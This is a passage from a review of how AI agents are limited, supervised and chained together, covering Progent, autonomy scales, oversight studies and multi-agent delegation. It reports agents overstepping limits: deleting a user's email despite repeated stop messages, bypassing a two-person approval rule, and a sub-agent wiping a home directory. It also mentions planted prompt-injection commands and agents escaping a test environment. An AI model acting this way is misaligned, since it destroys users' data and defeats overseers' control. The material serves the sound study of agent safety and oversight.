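In the early 2000s, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida worked on a more general solution. *Making Agents Acceptable to People* argues that explicit, enforceable policies should always limit an agent's autonomy, and that people should be able to keep adjusting them. Their system, KAoS, mainly used authorisations, which permit or forbid an action, and obligations, which require one. The Lisbon user might authorise the agent to pay for flights to Lisbon, and oblige it to send them the itinerary after each booking. KAoS enforced its policies from outside the agent, so enforcement didn't depend on the agent's code being correct or benign. Bradshaw and colleagues thought enforcement was only part of the problem, because people also had to find agents understandable and comfortable to work with.

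*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents built on language models. The system checks every tool call before it runs and blocks any call that no rule allows. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs. For the Lisbon trip, the rules might allow payment for a flight only if the destination is Lisbon and the fare is at most 400 euros, and allow email only to the conference organiser. There would be no rule for changing the calendar, so the agent couldn't change it.

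Few users would write such rules for every errand, so Progent has a language model write them from the request and propose changes as the agent learns more. A separate program then uses formal logic to check whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones didn't. If the agent finds the organiser's exact address and the model narrows the email rule to it, the change takes effect automatically. If a hotel's website contains a hidden command to forward the mailbox to a stranger, the model might propose a rule that allows this. Progent would classify that change as an expansion, which needs approval.

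Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of tasks in which an attacker plants commands where the agent will read them. On AgentDojo, which includes booking flights and restaurants, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without protection and 1.0% with Progent. On the other set, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. With Progent, the agents still finished about as many of their real tasks as without it. In these tests, Progent automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of the changes needed approval.

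The experiments measure resistance to attackers, and most of them used GPT-4o, now an old model. AuthorizationBench found that ordinary temptations led agents to exceed their authority more often than planted commands did. Progent should block a forbidden call whatever prompted it, but Shi and colleagues didn't measure how well it does so when there is no attack and the agent is just overeager to help.

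*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them. Having a model write the policies does not remove the risk of mistakes, because the model has to guess what the user meant to permit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request can produce rules that are too permissive.

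An agent can also cause harm without breaking any rule. An attacker could persuade it to favour one hotel among several acceptable ones. A limit of 400 euros on each fare wouldn't stop the agent from buying two tickets. The prepaid card would at least limit the total, so the two kinds of limit work better together.

### How limits change what users ask for

A limit can give users a reason to misdescribe what they want. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) gives the example of a program that bids in auctions for an advertiser, under a safety rule that caps its bids at 40% of the value the advertiser reports. If the best bid is half the true value, the advertiser can get the program to bid that amount by reporting 1.25 times the true value.

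Dube proves that if a limit changes what the agent would otherwise do for an honest user, but some request can still get the best result, then users have a reason to misreport. Dube also imposed a cap of this kind on language models from five providers, and with every model an inflated request got a better result than an honest one. Finding the right wording for such a request may be harder when the limit isn't a simple percentage.

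Suppose a harness, as a precaution, lets an agent spend at most 80% of the budget its user states. A user who has 900 euros will learn to state a budget of 1,125. If the supplier later removes the margin, the agent may spend the full 1,125. A fixed limit of 900 euros on the card prevents this, because it applies whatever the user writes. But it also prevents a user from booking a 950-euro trip, even if no other trip is suitable and they would gladly pay the difference.

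### Adjusting an agent's autonomy

Under adjustable autonomy, people can widen or narrow an agent's discretion as the work goes on. The Lisbon user might at first let the agent only search, then let it buy refundable tickets, and later let it arrange the whole trip. They could also let it book flights freely but never write to colleagues. Progent's rule for changing permissions is a cautious version of this, because it requires someone's consent to expand the agent's permissions but not to reduce them.

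Several researchers have published scales of autonomy. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, use five levels, which depend on how much of the program's behaviour the model determines. The examples here apply them to the Lisbon trip:

| Level | What the model determines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises the organiser's invitation |
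| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | Sends a request to the flight search or the hotel search |
| Tool call | Which tool runs, and with what inputs | Searches for flights on Tuesday evening |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop | Plans and books the trip |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes its own program to get a booking |

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, also has five levels. The levels are based on how broad the agent's tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and which outside tools the agent can access. The classification has a legal purpose and borrows from British law on self-driving vehicles, where responsibility shifts away from the user as the vehicle takes over.

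An agent's level on such a scale describes who makes the decisions, but it is a poor guide to the damage the agent can do. A coding agent in a sealed environment may write and run new programs without affecting anyone. An agent limited to a fixed list of tools could delete a company's data if one of those tools deletes storage volumes and its access token covers the whole account. Anyone who sets limits therefore needs to know the agent's permissions as well as its level.

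### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that nobody should build agents at the top of their scale, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They based this conclusion on claims about the benefits and harms of agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports. They sorted the claims by the value at stake, such as accuracy, privacy or safety, and considered how each changes as people give up more control.

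When an agent has little autonomy, a mistake may lead it to choose the wrong tool. In a multi-step agent, one mistake leads to others, and in a fully autonomous one, nothing limits how far the results can drift from what people wanted. One harm can also lead to another, as when an attacker takes over an agent, extracts confidential information and uses it to steal money or find new victims. People who trust the agent too much give it more chances to fail in this way. Above all, an agent free to write and run any code might override the controls people rely on to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

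The paper's most convincing point is about overriding controls. All the limits above work by limiting the harm an agent can do, so they are useless if the agent can remove them. In July 2026, 17 months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

The more general claim that risk rises with autonomy doesn't settle the matter because, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, some benefits rise too. A more autonomous agent can help with more things and needs less guidance. To show that the risks outweigh the benefits, someone would have to measure both, which a collection of published claims can't do. Their argument is therefore stronger against an agent with no outer boundary than against one with a lot of freedom inside a boundary that holds.

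The argument against tight limits is that they defeat the purpose of having an agent. An agent that isn't allowed to write to anyone can't resolve a clash with a meeting, and one that can spend only 200 euros can't book the evening flight. Users may also reject the limits, like the experienced Claude Code users who turned on automatic approval. Days after losing his database, Crane told ABC News that he would still use AI every day and that "you'd be stupid not to". Crane also said, according to Leib, that people were working with these tools at "lightning speed" and that he had thought his company was protected.

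How much useful work a limit blocks depends on how closely it fits the task. In the tests of Progent, a cruder defence that removed whole tools blocked more legitimate work than Progent did and stopped fewer attacks. Coding agents overstepped least in the cautious OpenHands harness, and they finished no fewer tasks there. So users don't always have to choose between safety and usefulness, but someone has to fit the limits to the task, and a user in a hurry is unlikely to do that.

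Someone other than the user can set an agent's limits and hold the power to lift them. Progent lets an organisation set rules that individual users and later updates can't loosen. An employer could fix the travel budget and forbid the agent to write to clients, and a traveller who was tired of being careful couldn't change either rule. If the only flight left was over budget, the traveller would have to get approval from someone with the authority to give it before the fare expired.

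## Supervision by people

A traveller who needs a manager's approval before a fare expires can book only if the manager sees the request, understands it and answers in time. Supervising a software agent depends on the same conditions, which get harder to meet as agents do more work between check-ins with a person.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

People can approve an action before it happens, watch the agent while it works, review the result afterwards, or settle in advance when the agent must stop and ask. The Lisbon user could do any of these:

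| Form | What the user does | What it needs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Says yes or no to the 290-euro fare | A request that makes the consequences clear | The user approves out of habit |
| Watching during the work | Follows the searches and emails on screen | An agent slow enough to follow and easy to interrupt | The user looks away, or sees the mistake too late |
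| Review afterwards | Reads the reservations and the sent mail | An accurate record and a way to undo mistakes | The tactless email has already gone out |
| Planning in advance | Tells the agent to ask before it changes anything that involves other people | Some idea of what could come up, and an agent that recognises it | Something comes up that the user didn't foresee |

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found a similar mixture. The developers set limits beforehand, worked out plans with the agent, monitored it in real time and reviewed its work at the end. Earlier research had mostly described oversight as a reaction to what an agent has already done, but these developers also tried to prevent problems.

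Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched an agent more or less closely depending on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Several skipped the reasoning the agent displayed because there was too much of it.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that designers explicitly choose a form of oversight for each kind of action. A log and a check afterwards may be enough when an agent is only browsing a website, while high-impact actions generally call for a preview or explicit approval. Raw logs are hard for most users to read, so Mittal and colleagues suggest screenshots or short video replays, which would let the Lisbon user check the reservation page without relying on the agent's report.

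### What an overseer needs

The Social Science Research Council, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists four components of effective oversight: knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing its actions, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time. If the Lisbon agent is about to pay for the wrong week, the user needs all four to prevent it. They have to know that the agent sometimes confuses dates, see the date it has chosen, have a way to stop the payment, and notice the mistake before the money has gone.

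Researchers who study teams of people and agents say that an agent should be observable, predictable and directable. An agent is observable if people can see its status and what it intends to do, predictable if they can foresee its behaviour well enough to plan around it, and directable if they can change its course.

A capable agent can be predictable about when it will stop and ask, even though not every step it takes can be predicted. A user who knows that the agent never pays without permission can leave it to search unattended.

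*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred both when people took part in every step and when the agent worked largely alone. What people could know, see, stop and undo depended critically on the agent's setup, not only on the model. In one incident, Amazon's agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass a rule that two people had to approve changes to live systems. It took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

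### The right to stop an agent and the means to do it

Summer Yue works on AI safety at Meta. In February 2026 she asked an agent built with OpenClaw, a program that ran on her own Mac mini, to suggest emails to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

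Her real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when the record of a run gets too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step engineers call compaction. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explained that her original instruction got lost during compaction. The agent then began deleting her email.

Her screenshots show her trying to stop it from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to continue looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue had to run to the computer, in her words, "like I was defusing a bomb". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she terminated the agent there.

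Yue had the right to stop the agent, and she could see what it was doing and understood it within a minute or so, but she had no working stop control on her phone. Her messages only gave more text to a model that had already lost one instruction and was now failing to follow others. A real stop control acts on the harness or on the agent's access to the mailbox, so it works whatever the model does with the user's messages. It also has to be where the user is, because an agent that someone can start from a phone but stop only from a computer in another room isn't very directable.

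The same applies to the rule that the agent should ask first. If the harness had blocked every deletion until Yue pressed a button, compaction couldn't have removed the rule. The problem hadn't appeared with the test inbox because it was too small to trigger compaction.

### Settling in advance when the agent must ask

Baum and colleagues call approval, monitoring and review "reactive" oversight, because people respond to what the agent proposes or does. They argue that an agent that takes many small actions also needs "anticipatory" oversight.

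In one example, a research-group leader's correspondence agent declines several meetings over a week, each for a good reason, such as a clash or an unfamiliar name. Most of the people it turns away are students who wanted supervision, because students tend to write at short notice. She cares a great deal about her students and would object to this pattern, but she could have approved every refusal without noticing it. By the time she saw it in a monthly review, some students would have gone without help.

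Baum and colleagues want her to write down what they call a normative agenda before the agent starts. It has four kinds of content, which for the Lisbon trip might be:

- **Purposes:** reach the conference before it opens, for under 900 euros.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** the agent may pay for travel and a hotel, but may not write to clients.
- **Considerations:** colleagues' goodwill matters more than a small saving.
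- **Escalation triggers:** the agent must ask before it changes anything that involves another person.

The user then inspects what happened and revises the agenda. If the agent asked about a two-euro price rise, the user could raise the limit for asking. If it booked a flight that landed at midnight, the user would discover a preference they had never stated. Baum and colleagues describe the process as a spiral because each round should improve the agenda.

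Anticipatory oversight is based partly on Sheridan's theory of how people supervise automatic systems, which gives the supervisor five jobs: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. People find monitoring the hardest to keep up, so anticipatory oversight moves effort into planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

The agenda must express reasons as well as fixed rules, people must be able to compare the agent's record with it, and revisions must take effect quickly. Baum and colleagues say people should postpone using a high-risk agent if nobody can make it meet these conditions.

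Their account is philosophical, and they don't test it on users. The escalation triggers are the part most likely to fail, because the agent has to recognise when to ask. In AuthorizationBench, when an agent both asked and overstepped, its first question usually came too late. A harness can enforce a trigger such as "any payment over 300 euros", but it can't easily detect that an email might lose the user a colleague's goodwill.

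### What people do with the power to approve

People like to keep the final say. Stout, Dennis and Wells (2014), in *The Buck Stops There*, gave 94 graduate business students a description of TARA, a software agent that would arrange their travel to job interviews. Some read that TARA would book the trip itself, while others read that it would recommend a choice and wait for approval. The students were more willing to delegate when TARA needed their approval. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but control accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their answers, compared with 33% for trust in the agent.

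Students who felt more accountable for the result were also more willing to delegate, the opposite of what Stout and colleagues had predicted. The researchers suspect that the students saw the agent as something to blame if the trip went wrong.

Over 80% of people said they would delegate their travel arrangements, but nobody in the experiment used TARA, so their answers reflect what they expected to want before they had approved anything. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes a later experiment in which people delegated everyday tasks, such as booking flights, to an agent that made a plan and then carried it out. The agents were useful when the plan was good and the user stayed involved, but people easily lost trust when a plausible plan turned out to be poor.

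Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how people respond when an agent asks for permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the day's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its goals and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

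One group approved or refused every action. For another, Claude Sonnet 5 had screened the actions beforehand, so eight ran automatically and the participants decided on the other ten. The last group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

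| Arrangement | Participants | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model screens the actions | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less than the group that approved everything. They also blocked about 14 points less than the group with the screening model, but that gap was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed most of the necessary actions. They also reported feeling similarly in control, so their sense of control did not indicate how well they were protected.

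The standing rules did little because people set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. When the agent asked about an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under standing rules.

Yan's experiment doesn't show why they approved so much. Some of the people most inclined to refuse had probably chosen "never", so their refusals were automatic and aren't counted among the answers to requests. But this isn't the whole explanation, because they also had the lowest overall share of overreach blocked, even with automatic refusals included. Perhaps people who have just written rules feel they have already dealt with the risk.

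Some of the approvals may also not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't need it. That included a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved. Someone may also decide, when asked, that $12 of travel insurance is a good idea. Not all the approvals were so harmless, though. Before the simulated day, participants had judged some of the same actions in short examples. In 56 cases, they had said "never" to an action but their rule was "ask". They later approved the action in 24 of those cases.

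The result from the group with the screening model is the most worrying. The model sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who still approved 46% of them. Asking people at the right moments is therefore not enough to prevent overreach. Fatigue can't explain much of this, as the session lasted about 11 minutes. However, participants had no real money or messages at stake and might be more careful with their own.

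Yan suggests showing users how many requests an "ask" rule is likely to produce, and turning repeated approvals into narrower rules. A user who keeps approving emails to the conference organiser could allow those automatically and still review emails to anyone else.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies weren't correspondingly better at correcting such actions once they were visible. No strategy scored best on every subjective measure.

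Chen and colleagues conclude that people intervened when they could tell that a moment called for judgement, and that having more controls was not enough. To the Lisbon user, a request that reads "Send email?" looks like all the others, while "Ask four colleagues to move Monday's meeting, to save 110 euros?" makes the decision much clearer.

### Why supervision wears people out

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the underlying problem long before such agents existed. She wrote about chemical plants and aircraft, where automatic systems do the routine work and a person takes over when something goes wrong.

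Operators lose manual skill when they stop using it, so an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after years of monitoring. Yet operators have to take over when the task demands the most skill. They also lack a feel for what the process is doing. Operators of manually controlled plants came in up to half an hour before their shift to get this feel, but someone answering an alarm may have to act at once.

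Supervisors also lose attention. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

Bainbridge's most serious irony applies directly to capable agents. If engineers use a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to judge which of those decisions to accept. Bainbridge called judging them "an impossible task" and thought a person could at most decide whether the computer's decisions seemed acceptable overall. To follow the details, the person would need a computer that used methods they could understand and worked at a speed they could keep up with, even if that made it less efficient.

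Mitchell and Ghosh, who had argued against building fully autonomous agents, extended this reasoning with Passi in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They sum up their view as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue their own goal, follow a long stream of plans and tool calls, and judge each request for approval as an expert would. Faced with many requests, people stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. They also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view. The more work they leave to the agent, the less they practice the skills they need to check it.

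Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Suppliers may treat approvals as evidence that an agent is doing well, and train later versions on them. If tired users approve whatever looks fluent, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to approve, and users would then read even less carefully.

This is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. There is good reason to believe that people tire of approving things and trust machines too readily. The evidence that supervising agents makes people permanently worse at supervising is thinner, and some of it comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show it happening in a particular product. The loss of skill also matters more for some tasks than others. A Lisbon user who hasn't booked a flight for three years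 may no longer know what a normal fare is, but can still see that the ticket is for the wrong week.

Some critics expect people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan that is already running. They also respond to the view that better explanations will solve the problem, saying that explanations help but can be wrong, and that a tired person may not read them. These replies show that adaptation isn't certain, but they don't rule it out. Even imperfect supervision can be worthwhile. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which people and agents together did better than agents alone.

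### How much to check

An invented example shows why a person who checks fewer actions can sometimes catch more harmful ones. An agent takes 200 actions a day for a small company, and two of them are harmful. A person needs 10 seconds to check an action; Yan's participants took about eight seconds per action when they approved everything. Vigilance here means the chance that the person notices a harmful action when checking it.

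| What the person checks | Time per day | Vigilance | Harmful actions missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 actions | 33 minutes | 80% | 0.4 |
| All 200 actions | 33 minutes | 40% | 1.2 |
| The 20 riskiest, which include 90% of the harmful ones | About 3 minutes | 80% | 0.56 |

In the last case, the 20 actions include 1.8 harmful ones on average. The person catches 80% of those, or 1.44, so 0.56 of the original two go uncaught. Checking every action catches more only if the person spots more than 72% of the harmful ones, which is hard to sustain day after day when 99 of every 100 actions are fine.

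The advantage depends on knowing which actions are risky. If the 20 chosen actions include only half of the harmful ones, the person misses 1.2 harmful actions a day, no better than the tired person who checks everything. Spot checks reveal this kind of mistake slowly. If the person also checked 10 of the other 180 actions at random, with the 90% ranking they would find a harmful one among them about once every four months.

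Even the best of these arrangements lets through 0.4 harmful actions a day, or nearly 150 a year. A company that can't accept that many needs not only a person who checks but also technical limits on what the agent can do and ways to undo its mistakes.

### Keeping overseers alert

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, some for developers and others for the organisations that use agents:

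| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The user writes down their own choice before seeing the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a related set of changes and presents them for review together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation plants known errors to see whether the overseer catches them |
| Training and exercises | People regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Overseers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
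| Role design | The overseer gains nothing from approving |

Several of these follow Bainbridge, who wanted operators to control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or at least to practise on a simulator. She noted the irony that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

She would have been wary of planted errors, though. She warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An organisation could reduce this problem by telling the overseer about each planted error straight afterwards. It would also learn how often the overseer catches errors, which approval rates alone can't show. With two planted errors a day, an overseer in the invented company would face 20 in ten working days. Someone who caught 16 would probably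 still be fairly vigilant, while someone who caught eight would need a rest or a different job. The planted errors must also be harmless if the overseer approves them.

Timing people's reviews is simpler, but the results are harder to interpret. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out that little interaction may mean that the user isn't paying attention or that they specified the task efficiently, and that a long exchange may consist of automatic requests for corrections. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge performance.

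Private users have no colleague to take the next shift and no employer to schedule breaks, so they depend mostly on what the supplier builds into the product. Early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much, so a supplier that makes users think before they approve could lose them to a competitor that doesn't.

Mitchell and colleagues also mention "guardian agents", which would watch for signs that the overseer was losing attention and then alert or help them. Bainbridge had already pointed out the problem that someone has to notice when an automatic alarm stops working.

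## Agents that delegate to other agents

A user who asks one agent to plan a trip may be relying on a dozen agents. An agent with a large job often hands parts of it to sub-agents because its model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Each sub-agent works through its share of the material and, as *SearchSwarm* (2026) explains, returns only a condensed result, which leaves the main agent room for other text. Giving the simpler parts to a cheaper model also saves money. The agents may also have to deal with agents that work for others, such as a hotel's booking agent or one that manages a colleague's calendar.

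Users may learn about the sub-agents only when something goes wrong. In July 2026 a user asked a Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the user's files, which the user's request had not authorised.

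### How a request changes along the chain

Suppose the Lisbon user also tells the main agent to ask before moving any meetings. The main agent tells a travel agent to book flights and a hotel for under 900 euros, and mentions that a meeting clashes with the cheapest flight. It leaves out the instruction to ask, since a travel agent has no obvious reason to touch the calendar. The travel agent sees that the cheapest flight would save 110 euros and asks a calendar agent whether the meeting could move. The calendar agent tells a colleague's agent that the meeting needs to move and suggests Thursday. The colleague's agent finds a free slot and accepts.

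No agent did anything very strange, but "could move" became "needs to move", and the user's condition disappeared at the first handoff. The agents also leave out details when they report back. The calendar agent reports the new time, the travel agent reports a flight for 180 euros, and the main agent tells the user only that the trip is booked and cost less than expected. To find out who decided to move the meeting, the user would need the trajectories of four agents, one of which works for the colleague. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, add that the head agent can more easily manipulate a user who deals only with it.

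Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls it "agency loss" when an agent departs from what its principal authorised or expected because of the way the delegation works. The theory has five sources of loss, all of which could affect the Lisbon trip:

| Source of loss | Example |
|---|---|
| Mandate | The main agent turns "under 900 euros" into "as cheap as possible" |
| Authority | The calendar agent has permission only to check whether the meeting could move, but moves it |
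| Information | The user gets a summary that leaves out the moved meeting |
| Coordination | Two sub-agents each book a hotel |
| Adaptation | The main agent learns from this trip that it may move meetings |

An attack or a broken tool can cause trouble at any of these points. Ferreira measures the loss as the value of the best action the principal's mandate allowed, minus the value of what the agent did, both judged by the mandate. Actions outside the agent's authority are counted separately as violations, so moving the meeting doesn't count as a gain even though it saved 110 euros. Ferreira's theory is conceptual, with no experiments.

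### Behaviour that comes from interaction

A group of agents may do something nobody expected even if every agent follows its instructions. Jennings (2000) stated this problem in *On agent-based software engineering* while arguing for building software out of agents. One of his examples was a factory that makes cars to order. A central schedule for the day rarely works out because machines break down and jobs overrun, so some manufacturers gave every part and machine its own agent. A part's agent negotiated with the machines' agents for the work it needed, and they rearranged the work among themselves when something failed.

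The same flexibility makes such systems hard to predict. Agents decide as they go whom to deal with, when and about what. An agent that receives a request may grant it, refuse it or bargain over it. Jennings also warned that interaction between agents can produce emergent behaviour, which nobody can explain by examining the agents one at a time.

Suppose a hotel's pricing program raises the rate by 2% after every ten enquiries, because enquiries usually mean demand. Forty people going to the Lisbon conference have agents that check the price every ten minutes in case it rises. Together the agents make 240 enquiries an hour, which raises the rate 24 times. After an hour, a 100-euro room costs about 161 euros, although nobody has booked one. Someone who knew both programs could predict this. But the hotel knows only its own rule, and a supplier that tested its travel agent on a copy of the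 website with fixed prices would see nothing wrong.

Jennings replied that designers can contain the problem by using rules of interaction they can analyse mathematically, fixing the organisational structure in advance, or limiting how the agents may deal with each other. The hotel could, for example, hold each quoted price for a day or accept only one enquiry an hour from each agent. Jennings accepted that such restrictions reduce the power of using agents. An agent that can ask only once an hour may miss a room that comes free for ten minutes.

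For the longer term, Jennings outlined a "social level" of description, covering the agents' roles, dependencies and organisational rules. Designers could then predict how the whole system would behave without studying how each agent works internally. People predict companies in roughly this way, since a customer can expect an invoice without knowing who works in accounts. But the approach works only if the agents mostly keep to their roles, and he acknowledged that they might deliberately break the rules.

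### Hierarchies that finish more and overstep more

Xu and colleagues tested what happens to a user's limits when agents pass work on. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user reserves some actions, such as sending or paying, for later approval. In one task, the agents must check a company's pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but must not issue any. The tools for the reserved actions are available throughout, and nobody attacks the system.

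The researchers gave these tasks to single agents, to networks of equal peers, and to hierarchies in which supervisors divide the work and pass it down. These are averages over five models:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Two to eight peers | 85.7% to 87.0% | 0.6% to 0.8% |
| Hierarchy with one level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
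| Two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Adding a third level of supervisors raised the completion rate by half a percentage point and the rate of overstepping by eight points. The number of agents wasn't the cause, because eight peers overstepped no more often than two did. But deeper hierarchies also involved more handoffs and tool use, so the experiment doesn't show that depth caused the whole rise.

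More than 70% of the lost limits disappeared at the first handoff, in both shallow and deep hierarchies. The lower levels mostly added agents that could act on a request already missing its limit.

A mixed team produced the most surprising result. In the hierarchies, teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol took forbidden actions in 1.0% of tasks, and teams of the weaker GPT-5.4 Nano did so in 9.4%. When Sol supervised Nano workers, the rate was 24.9%, although separate tests of the two models would probably have led people to expect something in between. Sol supervisors often left out the user's limit when they restated the task, but Sol workers rarely took the forbidden action anyway. Nano supervisors almost always passed the limit on. The mixed team therefore combined a supervisor that often omitted the limit with workers that were more likely to take the forbidden action. Companies have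 a financial reason to build such teams, because an expensive model directing cheap ones costs less than a team of expensive ones.

### The arithmetic of a five-link chain

Suppose each of five links in a chain stays within the user's limits 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the whole chain does so is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77.$$

Each link oversteps once in 20 tasks, but the chain does so more than once in five.

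Failures in a chain of agents aren't independent. If one agent leaves out a limit the user set when it passes on a task, every later agent works without that limit and can break the user's instructions while following its own perfectly. Agents built on the same model may also misread the same phrase in the same way. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, warns that relying on a few models creates a "cognitive monoculture" in which many agents could fail together.

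If each link still has its 95% record, the chain's record lies between 75%, if no two links fail on the same task, and 95%, if they always fail on the same ones. Shared weaknesses make a chain overstep less often than it would if failures were independent, but they also make checking much less effective. Suppose an agent oversteps in 5% of tasks and a second agent checks its work. If the checker misses one violation in 20, only 0.25% of tasks end in an uncaught violation. If the checker has misunderstood the request in the same way as the first agent, it approves the same mistakes and the figure stays at 5%.

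Dependence between links also affects which one is worth fixing. With five equal and independent links, making one of them perfect raises the chain's success rate from 77% to 81%. In a chain with the same initial success rate but 70% of failures starting at the first handoff, making that handoff perfect would raise the rate to about 93%, as long as later agents didn't lose what it had preserved.

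### Span of control and the authority gradient

Tomašev and colleagues borrow several ideas from the study of human organisations, including span of control, the number of workers one manager can effectively manage. For agents, it determines how many supervising agents a system needs, and how many agents a person can oversee without tiring or missing too much. It also determines how long the chains of delegation are. Directing 64 workers takes two levels of supervisors if each can manage eight others, and six levels if each can manage only two. Condensed reports let a supervising agent manage more sub-agents, but it then sees less of what each one does.

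In aviation, an authority gradient is a gap in experience or rank so large that people stop communicating properly. A senior pilot may give too little instruction, assuming that a junior one knows what to do, and the junior may not dare to object. Tomašev and colleagues expect something similar between agents. A capable agent may give a weaker one a task that is too hard for it, and the weaker one may accept it because language models tend to comply with whoever instructs them. In a long chain, each agent could then pass on a small misunderstanding without questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues propose building agents that object or ask a person when a request is permitted but ambiguous.

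The mixed team in Xu and colleagues' experiment only partly fits this account. Sol dropped the user's limits nearly as often when its workers were also Sol as when they were weaker, so the gap in ability doesn't explain why it dropped them. Once the limits were dropped, though, the weaker workers were much more likely than the Sol workers to take the forbidden action.

### Google DeepMind's proposal

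*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a design for how agents might delegate to each other across the whole internet, but doesn't test it.

An agent would first split the task into parts whose results somebody can check. "Find a nice hotel" is too subjective to check, so the Lisbon agent might ask for three hotels within 15 minutes' walk of the venue for under 130 euros a night, and leave the choice to the user. If a part is still too hard to verify, the agent would split it again.

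It would then match each part to another agent. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that a central register of agents could grow large enough, and prefer markets in which agents bid for work and prove their skills with digital certificates. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) shows why proof is important: an agent competing for work has an incentive to exaggerate its quality, and unverified claims can make the matching worse. Agents are also far from perfect at delegating. In *DecisionBench* (2026), which tests how models hand parts of long tasks to other models, perfect delegation would have raised the results by 15 to 31 percentage points.

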